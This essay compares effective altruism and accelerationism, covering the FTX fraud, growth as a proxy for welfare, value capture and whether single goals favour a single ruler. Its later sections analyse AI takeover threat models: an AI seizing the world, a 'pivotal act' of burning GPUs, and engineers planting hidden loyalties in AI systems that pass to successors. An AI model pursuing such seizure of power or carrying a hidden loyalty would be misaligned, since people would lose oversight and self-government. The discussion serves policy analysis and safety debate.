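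The rule does most harm when the player has to stake everything. A gambler betting money instead of a planet could stake 2% of it each time at the same odds, the share that makes a fortune grow fastest in the long run. Growth would be slow, typically about 22% over a thousand rounds, but the gambler would never go broke.

Bankman-Fried thought that altruists should take bigger risks than other people. A second million dollars does much less for a selfish person than the first, because one person can only take so many holidays, but an altruist can save as many lives with the second million as with the first. When the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked whether risk-neutral philanthropists would therefore become the world's richest people, Bankman-Fried said he expected altruists to be over-represented among "the most and maybe least successful".

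This is reasonable advice for small donors, whose gifts won't use up any good opportunity, but it was much worse advice for him. By early 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, he had become the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. At that scale the best opportunities run out. In GiveWell's example, $1 million of malaria nets saved 200 lives, but $3 million saved only 450. If a charity with $1 million accepted a 40% chance of tripling its money and a 60% chance of losing it all, it would have $1.2 million on average but would save an average of only 180 lives, compared with 200 if it didn't take the bet.

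### What happened at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX, where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrency, and a trading firm called Alameda. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that, according to the appeal judges, he spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments while telling customers, investors and regulators that deposits were safe, and he falsified records to hide it.

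The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that FTX's customers lost about $8 billion, its investors $1.7 billion and its lenders $1.3 billion. The bankruptcy estate has since repaid most customers the dollar value of their accounts on the day FTX went bankrupt, so they missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. In June 2026 the appeal court upheld the conviction and, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*, an $11 billion forfeiture order. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon that same week.

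On appeal, Bankman-Fried argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that people would eventually have got their money back. The judges replied that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money", as ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports. Ord agrees that moving the money would have been wrong even if a lucky trade had saved the company. Someone who judged the decision only by its expected value, however, would have to consider the odds of such a rescue.

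### Was effective altruism to blame?

Judge Kaplan evidently thought Bankman-Fried's philosophy was relevant at sentencing. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a courtroom reporter's account in which Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin over whether life on Earth continued.

The case for blaming EA starts with what Bankman-Fried said. Months before his company failed, he explained in public that he felt strongly about being neutral to risk, which most fraudsters don't do. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin reports Vipul Naik's view that EA as a whole was too keen on encouraging young people to take risks such as founding companies. The movement also helped Bankman-Fried's reputation. 80,000 Hours had presented him as a positive example of someone ambitiously pursuing a high-impact career, before withdrawing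 its endorsement in November 2022.

Ord accepts some of this. He told 80,000 Hours that if everyone had looked blankly at Bankman-Fried's ideas, he might not have gone through with his plans. Instead, Bankman-Fried found a community that took seriously the idea that making ten times as much money might do ten times as much good. Ord also thinks Bankman-Fried traded on the reputation that effective altruists gave him. Ord had thought him willing to cut corners, but not to take people's life savings.

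But Bankman-Fried's parents raised him on utilitarianism, and he was committed to it before he heard of EA. Utilitarianism puts fewer limits than EA does on what people may do for the greater good, so he could have reached the same conclusions without EA. He also already cared about factory farming, a cause that could absorb almost any fortune, so he didn't need longtermism to want billions.

Other cryptocurrency founders committed fraud without any of these ideas. Do Kwon of Terraform Labs and Alex Mashinsky of Celsius, whose companies also failed in 2022, both later pleaded guilty, and neither was an effective altruist. They needed only low interest rates, weak regulation and customers who didn't ask questions. It is also not obvious that a utilitarian should have approved of what Bankman-Fried did. He risked other people's savings and the reputation of every cause he supported, and a careful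 utilitarian would have counted both risks.

On this evidence, Bankman-Fried's ideas probably made him more willing to take enormous risks, and the effective altruism movement made it easier for others to trust him. It is much less clear that his ideas made him steal. Ord says he doesn't know Bankman-Fried's motives, and a trial could establish what Bankman-Fried did without establishing why.

The case also suggests why character matters more for some people than for others. Ord compares character to a number, usually between −1 and +1, that multiplies a person's impact. A dishonest person with £200 to give can't do much harm, but a negative multiplier does far more damage when the person has billions. Ord counts Bankman-Fried as an example.

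### Growth as a stand-in for welfare

Accelerationists also rely on a proxy. Andreessen's manifesto favours growth largely because growth makes lives longer and more comfortable, and that reason holds only to the extent that growth keeps doing so.

In poor countries, growth has been an excellent proxy for welfare. Life expectancy in South Korea has risen from about 55 in 1960 to more than 83, while income per person has grown more than twentyfold. In surveys that compare countries, life satisfaction also rises by roughly the same amount each time income doubles. On that pattern, an extra $1,000 a year raises satisfaction about 35 times as much for someone who lives on $1,000 as for someone who lives on $50,000. Anyone who wants growth for the sake of welfare should therefore care a good deal about who gets the extra income.

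The link is weaker in countries that are already rich. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that Americans had become much richer since the Second World War without becoming happier. Income per person in the United States has more than doubled since then, but the share of people who call themselves very happy has not risen. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 that satisfaction had grown with income in many other countries, and that the typical American's income had grown less than the average. In China, reported life satisfaction fell between 1990 and the early 2000s even though the economy grew very quickly, perhaps because millions of people lost secure jobs. Satisfaction later recovered.

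Economic growth also doesn't always bring better health. In the United States, life expectancy fell between 2014 and 2017, largely because of drug overdoses, even though the economy grew every year. Costa Ricans live about two years longer than Americans on roughly a third of the income.

An older case shows that a city can be rich and unhealthy. In about 1841 Liverpool was one of the richest ports in the world, but a child born there could expect to live to about 26, against about 41 in England and Wales as a whole. Trade had drawn people into crowded streets with filthy water. Growth later helped to pay for the sewers that saved their grandchildren, but only after councils had decided to build them. Wealth and public health were more like the x and y of √(xy) than like substitutes. An accelerationist can fairly add that a poor town couldn't have afforded the sewers, even with an excellent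 council.

Energy use, Verdon's preferred measure, tracks welfare less closely. Britain uses at least a quarter less energy than it did in 2000, which puts it slightly lower on the Kardashev scale, yet its economy is larger and its people live about three years longer. Some of the saving comes from importing goods that Britain used to make, but more efficient cars, boilers and power stations account for much of the rest.

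The double-or-nothing game also applies to accelerationism, as Leahy's comparison with rolling dice suggested. If new technology brought a 1% risk of extinction each decade, humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Verdon replies that standing still is also a gamble. If a stagnant civilisation faced a 2% risk each decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 13%. The argument for speed therefore depends on which risk is larger, and growth figures can't show which is, since every decade before the disaster would look like a success.

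### Value capture

Goodhart's law describes people who pursue a poor substitute for what they want and would be annoyed if they noticed the gap. In a 2024 paper, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen used the term "value capture" for cases where people stop wanting the original thing. It happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and adopts that version in place of their own values.

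Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up walking on a sprained ankle to reach 10,000 steps. A student might arrive at university curious about history and leave caring mainly about grades. Both might feel that nothing has gone wrong, because they now judge themselves by steps or grades and are doing well by that standard.

Nguyen thinks numbers are attractive because they are clear and everybody can use the same ones. But a measure that works for everybody can't account for one person's circumstances. He compares adopting it to buying clothes off the rack and never altering them to fit. Some changes in what a person values are harmless. A man who takes up running for his health and discovers he loves racing has gained a value, provided he can still tell when racing is doing him too much harm.

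An effective altruist is at risk if she shifts from caring about children with malaria to caring about cost per life saved. Both concerns would lead her to fund the same nets, so for a long time nobody could see the difference. It would show only when the number no longer reflected what helped the children, for example if she defended an estimate after learning that it was wrong. GiveWell's staff have some protection because they also weigh things outside their main score. The circles Karnofsky described, where people compete to seem extreme, increase the risk.

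Accelerationists have a similar problem with online approval. Their movement developed on a social network that displays likes and follower counts, and bold slogans attract more of both than careful ones. Verdon was more moderate in a three-hour debate than in his posts. This fits Nguyen's theory but is weak evidence for it, because many people exaggerate online while remaining clear about what they want.

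### Targets, limits and rules

One remedy is to stop at good enough. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal meant keeping many variables within acceptable limits, as a body does with its temperature, salt and sugar. In the funder's case, taking the first project that scored above 2 worked almost as well with blunders as without them. But when there were no blunders, it achieved only a little over half as much value as maximising did, which is a lot to give up for safety when the value is children's lives. A limited target also doesn't restrict how people reach it, so someone who wants only £10,000 might still steal it.

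A commenter on Karnofsky's post who works in operations research suggested robust optimisation, which means choosing the option whose worst plausible result is best. Suppose two goods, x and y, can replace each other, but nobody knows their relative worth, and x might deserve anything from 30% to 90% of the weight. Putting all 100 units into x would be worth between 30 and 90. An even split would be worth 50 whatever the weights, so a cautious person would choose that. Somebody still has to decide which possibilities are plausible.

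If value is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how good any outcome can be, no tiny chance of a vast prize can outweigh everything else. But a distant limit isn't enough. Someone who valued Earths equally up to a maximum of 1,000 would keep playing Cowen's game until they had 512, when another round would first look like a bad bet. Their chance of winning the nine rounds in a row needed to get there is about 1 in 430. To refuse the first bet, a person must value the second Earth noticeably less than the first. That seems sensible for Earths, but a limit also has the unpleasant implication that saving another billion people would hardly matter to someone close to it.

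Side-constraints would have been enough to prevent the fraud at FTX, because someone committed to never taking customers' money without permission would have refused whatever the odds were. A maximiser can also have reasons to adopt such rules. Ord points out that early utilitarians advised against calculating the effects of every act, because people judge in their own favour. Someone who always calculated might conclude that they would get more happiness from a friend's possession than the friend does, and take it.

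In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) doubts that rules are secure when they rest on utilitarian grounds. A utilitarian will eventually meet a case where breaking the rule clearly does more good, and must then either break it or keep it for no reason that their theory recognises. People who believe that theft is wrong in itself don't face this difficulty, so they are safer to trust with other people's money. Despite doubting such rules, Roff thinks that constraints may be the simplest remedy for AI systems built to maximise a reward.

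Even firm rules against lying and stealing don't prevent all the damage that maximising can do. Bankman-Fried could have gambled away a fortune of his own, and the German foresters cleared the undergrowth without cheating anyone. The foresters would have needed a different kind of rule to protect the forest, such as one that kept part of every wood wild however much timber it could have produced.

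## Does a single goal lead to a single centre of power?

Someone who maximises the wrong thing does damage in proportion to what they control. The German foresters, for example, could ruin only the forests they managed. It therefore matters whether people with one overriding goal tend to want one ruler. The two movements sound least alike on this question. Accelerationists have opposed central control since their founding post, while some writers whom effective altruists admire have argued that a single power may be the only way to keep the world safe.

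### From one goal to one ruler

The argument is that anyone who wants as much as possible of one thing, such as happiness, has a reason to want control of everything. People with different tastes get in the way, because they use land and energy for cathedrals or racing cars when the same resources could have produced more happiness. Whoever controlled everything could put all of it to the best use. Power helps with almost any goal, so the reasoning isn't limited to happiness. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examines it in his essays on "otherness and control", gives the joking example of someone who has to become dictator of the universe in order to fetch coffee "maximally hard".

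People can want more of something without trying to take everything. Suppose a country has a tenth of the world's resources and could fight for the rest, but would lose what it has if it were defeated. Whether it should fight depends on how much it values the extra resources.

| How the country values resources | Chance of winning it needs before it fights |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much is ten times as good | Over 10% |
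| Value rises with the square root of resources | Over 32% |
| A twentieth of the world is enough | It never fights |

If the war destroyed half of everything, the first two figures would rise to 20% and 45%. Each of these countries could have a single goal, but only the first is very dangerous to its neighbours. Carlsmith likewise argues that people and AI systems have less reason to seek power if they get little from extra resources or care only about the near future. He adds that someone who would accept power if it had no downside, ethical or otherwise, is very different from someone trying to become a dictator.

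Strong longtermists are closest to the first row. In Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid calculation, twice as many future lives are twice as valuable, no matter how large the number. Anyone who reasons that way and ignores side-constraints has a motive to take large risks for control of the future.

### The case for a Gardener

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many effective altruists read, made a famous argument for a single power in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, though he started from many values rather than one. He uses "Moloch" to mean competition that nobody controls. If a bakery gives its staff an hour a day to play music and its rival doesn't, the rival can sell cheaper bread. Alexander thinks every such contest rewards whoever gives up something good for an advantage, and that in the long run art, love and philosophy will all be given up too. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes,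 he says the only way out is to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values".

Someone with many values can want a single centre of power. Alexander wants a Gardener so that many values can survive, and the Gardener would be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with one decision-making agency at the top. Someone who cared only about capturing energy would have much less reason to want a Gardener, since competition already rewards energy capture.

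Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2004, suggesting that beings who spend time on play and humour might lose out to beings who only work, and that only a singleton could prevent this. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he added an argument about dangerous inventions. Suppose a student could build a nuclear bomb with kitchen equipment. If one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be 8,000 people. Bostrom argued that civilisation could survive such an invention only if governments could watch nearly everybody and act together, but he acknowledged that the same surveillance would also be useful to a tyrant.

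To see what each side is worried about, suppose each independent power has a 1% chance of wrecking the world and a 20% chance of having good values.

| Independent powers | Chance that at least one wrecks the world | Chance that at least one has good values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |

With a single power, the world is probably safe from destruction, but there is an 80% chance that nobody with good values has any say. With a hundred powers, somebody with good values almost certainly has a say, but the world probably doesn't survive. These numbers are invented, and real governments influence one another, but the example shows why the argument depends so much on how easily one power can destroy the rest. Buterin's d/acc is an attempt to make destruction harder without reducing the number of powers.

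Alexander wrote that a world coordinated from above could get Stalin, and he called the choice a really hard problem before siding with the Gardener. Yudkowsky has suggested something less permanent, a single "pivotal act" that would stop anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and mentions it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do.

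### Trusting nature and wanting control

Carlsmith thinks the urge to take control comes partly from what he calls deep atheism, a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence as such. Someone with this outlook doesn't expect evolution, markets or a clever machine to produce anything good unless a person with good values is in control. He shares much of this outlook, including the worry about AI, but he sees a danger in it. In the starkest version of Yudkowsky's picture, every sufficiently capable agent wants to rule if ruling is easy enough. An AI that seizes the world is then behaving normally, and the people who feared it object only to its values, since they would have liked to take control themselves.

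Anyone who accepts that picture loses a useful reason to distrust their own ambitions. Most people are suspicious of anyone who seeks power, and Carlsmith thinks they have good reason to be, given what happened under Stalin. Effective altruists often meet this suspicion, and people tend to remain suspicious even when told that the goal is to do good.

He criticises the opposite mistake, trusting whatever wins, at least as strongly. He thinks most accelerationists simply like technology and doubt that AI is very dangerous, and that few would follow Nick Land in siding with capitalism wherever it leads. He asks anyone who would whether that includes the people whom the winner puts in prison camps.

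### Can competition end with one winner?

Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, have an argument against central control that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they say that a hierarchy can't cope with corruption at its "root nodes", the positions on which everything below depends. If one agency approved every medicine in the world, a company that bribed its director could put every patient at risk. With twenty agencies each covering a twentieth of the world's patients, the same bribe would endanger only the patients under one agency. Jezos and bayeslord also expect their archipelago of competing states to settle on several workable kinds of government rather than one.

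In July 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon put to Verdon the natural objection that unchecked competition can itself end with one winner. Standard Oil came close, refining about 90% of American oil by the early 1880s. New rivals had cut its share to about two thirds by the time the US Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. An accelerationist could cite those rivals as evidence that competition erodes monopolies, but a sceptic could reply that this took thirty years.

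AI could be worse than oil if AI systems do the research that improves AI. Suppose one company's AI is 10% more capable than another's. If both improve by the same percentage each year, the gap stays at 10%. But if each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, the gap widens. By the time the weaker AI is ten times as capable as it was at the start, the stronger one has improved a hundredfold and is eleven times as capable as the weaker one.

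That calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, researchers change jobs, companies publish their research, and rivals can train a model on a better model's answers, a practice known in the industry as distillation. Copying helps stop a leader from getting out of reach. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) sympathises with the Chinese and other laboratories that release their models for anyone to download, and finds it hard to take seriously the complaint that they are "distillation attackers".

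An accelerationist who dislikes central control therefore has to believe either that copying will always be fast enough or that somebody should step in when it isn't. Jezos and bayeslord give nobody that role. Verdon's more recent view that some central authority is useful would allow a competition regulator, but a regulator strong enough to break up the leading AI company would itself be a formidable centre of power.

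### Alexander's plan C

Twelve years after *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander made a much more practical argument about who should have power. In *Against SURA*, he attacked an idea he thought was gaining ground among people worried about AI, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Under his definition, a company that takes the danger seriously should stop building advanced AI even if it expects its competitors to continue. Its worried employees should resign, including those who work on safety. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries won't.

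Alexander's first choice, plan A, is a pause that everyone joins, including governments. If nobody can arrange one, plan C is for the companies that care most about safety to get as far ahead as they can, stop when their AI is about to become truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it just before less careful companies caught up.

*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2 November 2026) sets out Alexander's reasons for opposing SURA before disagreeing with them. Alexander thinks plan A is best but probably won't happen, so a large part of humanity's chance of surviving depends on plan C. Plan C needs careful people inside the leading companies, and SURA tells them to leave. He also thinks SURA makes a general pause less likely. In his view, SURA makes sense only for people who hold some combination of other beliefs, such as that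 plan C is nearly hopeless or that racing to build superintelligence is simply evil.

Some invented figures show how much depends on plan C. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if there is a general pause, and a successful SURA campaign would raise the chance of a pause from 20% to 30%. In the first two rows below, the campaign also makes plan C a quarter less likely to work.

| Chance that plan C works, without and with SURA | Humanity's chance without SURA | Humanity's chance with SURA |
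|---|---|---|
| 60%, falling to 45% | 66% | 59% |
| 10%, falling to 7.5% | 26% | 32% |
| 60%, staying at 60% | 66% | 69% |

Alexander's advice is right in the first row. In the second row, plan C was never worth much, so SURA is the better choice. The third row is closer to Mowshowitz's view, because he doubts that SURA would harm plan C much.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, the economics blogger Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. He argues that safety takes money and time, so a company needs a lead and some market power to invest in it. He adds that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This case for concentration is partly persuasive, because a firm with a rival one week behind can't spend a month on tests without losing its lead. But although a monopoly would have time for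 tests, it would have no competitor to make it look bad if it skipped them.

### Is plan C a polite bid for power?

Buterin, who says he has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, replied on 28 November. He compares plan C with an American tech entrepreneur's tweet, which he calls openly domineering and jingoistic. Alexander's version sounds wise and careful, but Buterin thinks the two plans are the same in practice. In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good people, and that we should therefore hurry to build it before the bad people do.

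Buterin makes his case with one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which distinguished weapons that work better for whoever is right from weapons that work equally well for anybody. Logical argument favours whoever is right because at its best it can prove only true things, whereas a bad person's punches hurt as much as a good person's. A lead in AI, like violence, works equally well for anybody. Buterin also asks readers to consider that most conflicts may be between two sides with equally good reasons to think themselves right, which is close to what Berlin had said about values.

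According to *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), a report on the essay by the news site EconoTimes, Buterin thinks that if several laboratories followed plan C, each could come to see the others' decisions as dangerous, which would lead to an arms race between companies that all claimed to be protecting the public. Another EconoTimes report, *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), describes one of his alternatives, which is to split the numbers that make up an AI model between several countries so that no organisation holds the whole model.

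In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice has always been a mutual pause, and his second a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but denies that the next step would then be to press the better side to surrender. He says war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like all countries to give up their nuclear weapons together, but he doesn't think one country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

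Alexander and the entrepreneur do differ, then. If China offered a pause that inspectors could check, Alexander would want the United States to accept, and somebody who wanted American dominance for its own sake would not. But a Chinese official who sees an American laboratory speed up can't tell which of the two is in charge, and will probably respond to both in the same way. So Buterin is right about how plan C looks from outside, and that matters a good deal in a race.

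Plan C also needn't end with a single ruler. If the careful companies release a safe AI in March and their rivals catch up in June, the world has several powerful AI systems and no singleton. A singleton would emerge only if the first AI could stop the others and its owners chose to use it that way. But Alexander asks for a lead, and a large enough lead would let a company rule whether or not it had planned to.

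### The case for stopping anyway

Mowshowitz says little about domination. His main objection is that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to carry on. He agrees with Alexander that a general pause may not happen and that the world as a whole should prepare for that, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But this doesn't mean every person or group has to prepare for both outcomes. One researcher can resign and warn the public while another stays and works on safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the two mostly help each other. He expects moderate versions of SURA to improve even plan C's chances, though he isn't sure. He also thinks that employees who quit and raise the alarm obviously get attention, and that a careful company that pushes AI forward uses up time that everyone needs.

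In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) complains that Alexander chose the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped trying to make its AI more capable. It decides for itself what the pause covers, and moves its staff to safety research and existing products instead of dismissing them. If nobody follows, it resumes the work it stopped. The company would lose some of its lead, but not all of it.

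Irving argues that "we'll stop if you stop" is no easier a promise to get than "we'll stop", though many people assume it is. A company that makes the conditional promise has to judge from unclear evidence whether its rivals have stopped, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. His plan also answers part of Alexander's complaint about surrender, since a country that offers a one-month ceasefire hasn't surrendered.

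Pace rejects the comparison with Ukraine and instead imagines that some Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government. A group of citizens also arms itself, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In Pace's last example, a safety company decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the people building the other one.

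Pace has found the weak point in Alexander's analogies. A company that loses control of its own AI could kill the people it meant to protect, while Ukraine's shells don't threaten to destroy Ukraine. But the Mexican example has a weakness too, because it includes a government that can arrest both groups. No authority can yet stop every AI company in the world, which is why Alexander wants a plan C.

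### Longtermists who fear concentrated power

Some of the most detailed work on how AI could produce a dictator comes from longtermists. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group where MacAskill also works, published *AI-Enabled Coups*. They share Buterin's worry that a dictator with robot soldiers wouldn't need human ones, who can refuse orders, and they worry that AI could replace officials and engineers in the same way.

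They describe several ways it might happen. A president could insist on military AI systems that obey the president rather than the law. An engineer could give an AI a hidden loyalty, and if that AI then helped to design its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to all of them. Or a company's leaders could keep their best system to themselves, which would give them the equivalent of a huge staff of brilliant strategists and hackers while everyone else had an older model. They want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions.

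A company that followed plan C would be in exactly the position that worries them, with a small group privately holding the most capable AI in the world. Hadshar and Davidson had already considered, in December 2024, whether the West should merge its leading AI efforts into one project, and tentatively decided that it shouldn't, largely because a merger would concentrate power. So longtermists disagree about this, mostly over which danger is bigger.

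MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, which began to appear in August 2025, explain why someone who cares mainly about the far future might want power to stay divided. He separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. If the chance of survival is 80%, but a surviving civilisation would on average achieve only a tenth of what it could, the future is worth 8% of the best possible one. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, while ensuring that a surviving civilisation achieved all it could would raise it to 80%.

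MacAskill also thinks we could easily fail to reach a very good future. A civilisation could be rich, peaceful and free, and still lose most of its value through one moral mistake, such as mistreating billions of digital minds. In an essay with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that people with different values might avoid this by trading. If ten powers shared the galaxy and only one cared about digital minds, it could offer the others something they wanted in return for treating those minds well. This is Ord's moral trade between Amir and Beth on a much larger scale. It works only if somebody who cares about the neglected value has something to offer, so it couldn't happen under a single ruler who didn't care. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that having several powers also carries a danger, because one could threaten to do something horrible unless the others gave it what it wanted.

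Longtermists can therefore start from one overriding concern and end up wanting many centres of power, which is good evidence that a single goal needn't lead to a single ruler. But their opposition to a single ruler isn't guaranteed to last, because it rests on an estimate of how such rule would turn out. A longtermist who opposes it because it would probably go wrong could come to support it on learning that it would probably go well, while someone who thinks that people have a right to govern themselves would still oppose it.

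### Money in the 2026 elections

People with views about AI similar to those of the two movements paid for campaigns in the 2026 US elections, though neither movement ran candidates itself. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Much of the money came from Marc Andreessen's investment firm and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

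| Fund | What it wants | Money announced by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation of AI | $125 million |
| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | $20 million from Anthropic |

The fund closer to accelerationism had about six times as much money as Anthropic gave that fund's opponents. The figures show a few very rich donors on each side trying to decide who writes the rules. They don't show what each side finally spent, because they come from early in the campaign and compare one fund's total with a single gift to the other. They also don't measure the movements, since many of the donors would reject both labels.

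Leading the Future's aims also fit awkwardly with e/acc's founding ideas. It favours one national AI policy over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Jezos and bayeslord wanted an archipelago of places that try different rules, and the fifty American states are about as close to that as anyone has come. One respectable argument for a national law is that a start-up can't afford lawyers for fifty sets of rules while Google can, but such a law would still let a central government overrule local experiments.

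Their opponents on the safety side are accused of wanting rules that only a few large companies could meet. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that the fear of AI is sincere. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He adds that the company leaders who now give these warnings gave them before they had companies. This answers the accusation of bad faith well, but a licence costing $50 million would keep small companies out whatever its purpose, so people who want both safety and many centres of power have to consider who could afford to comply.
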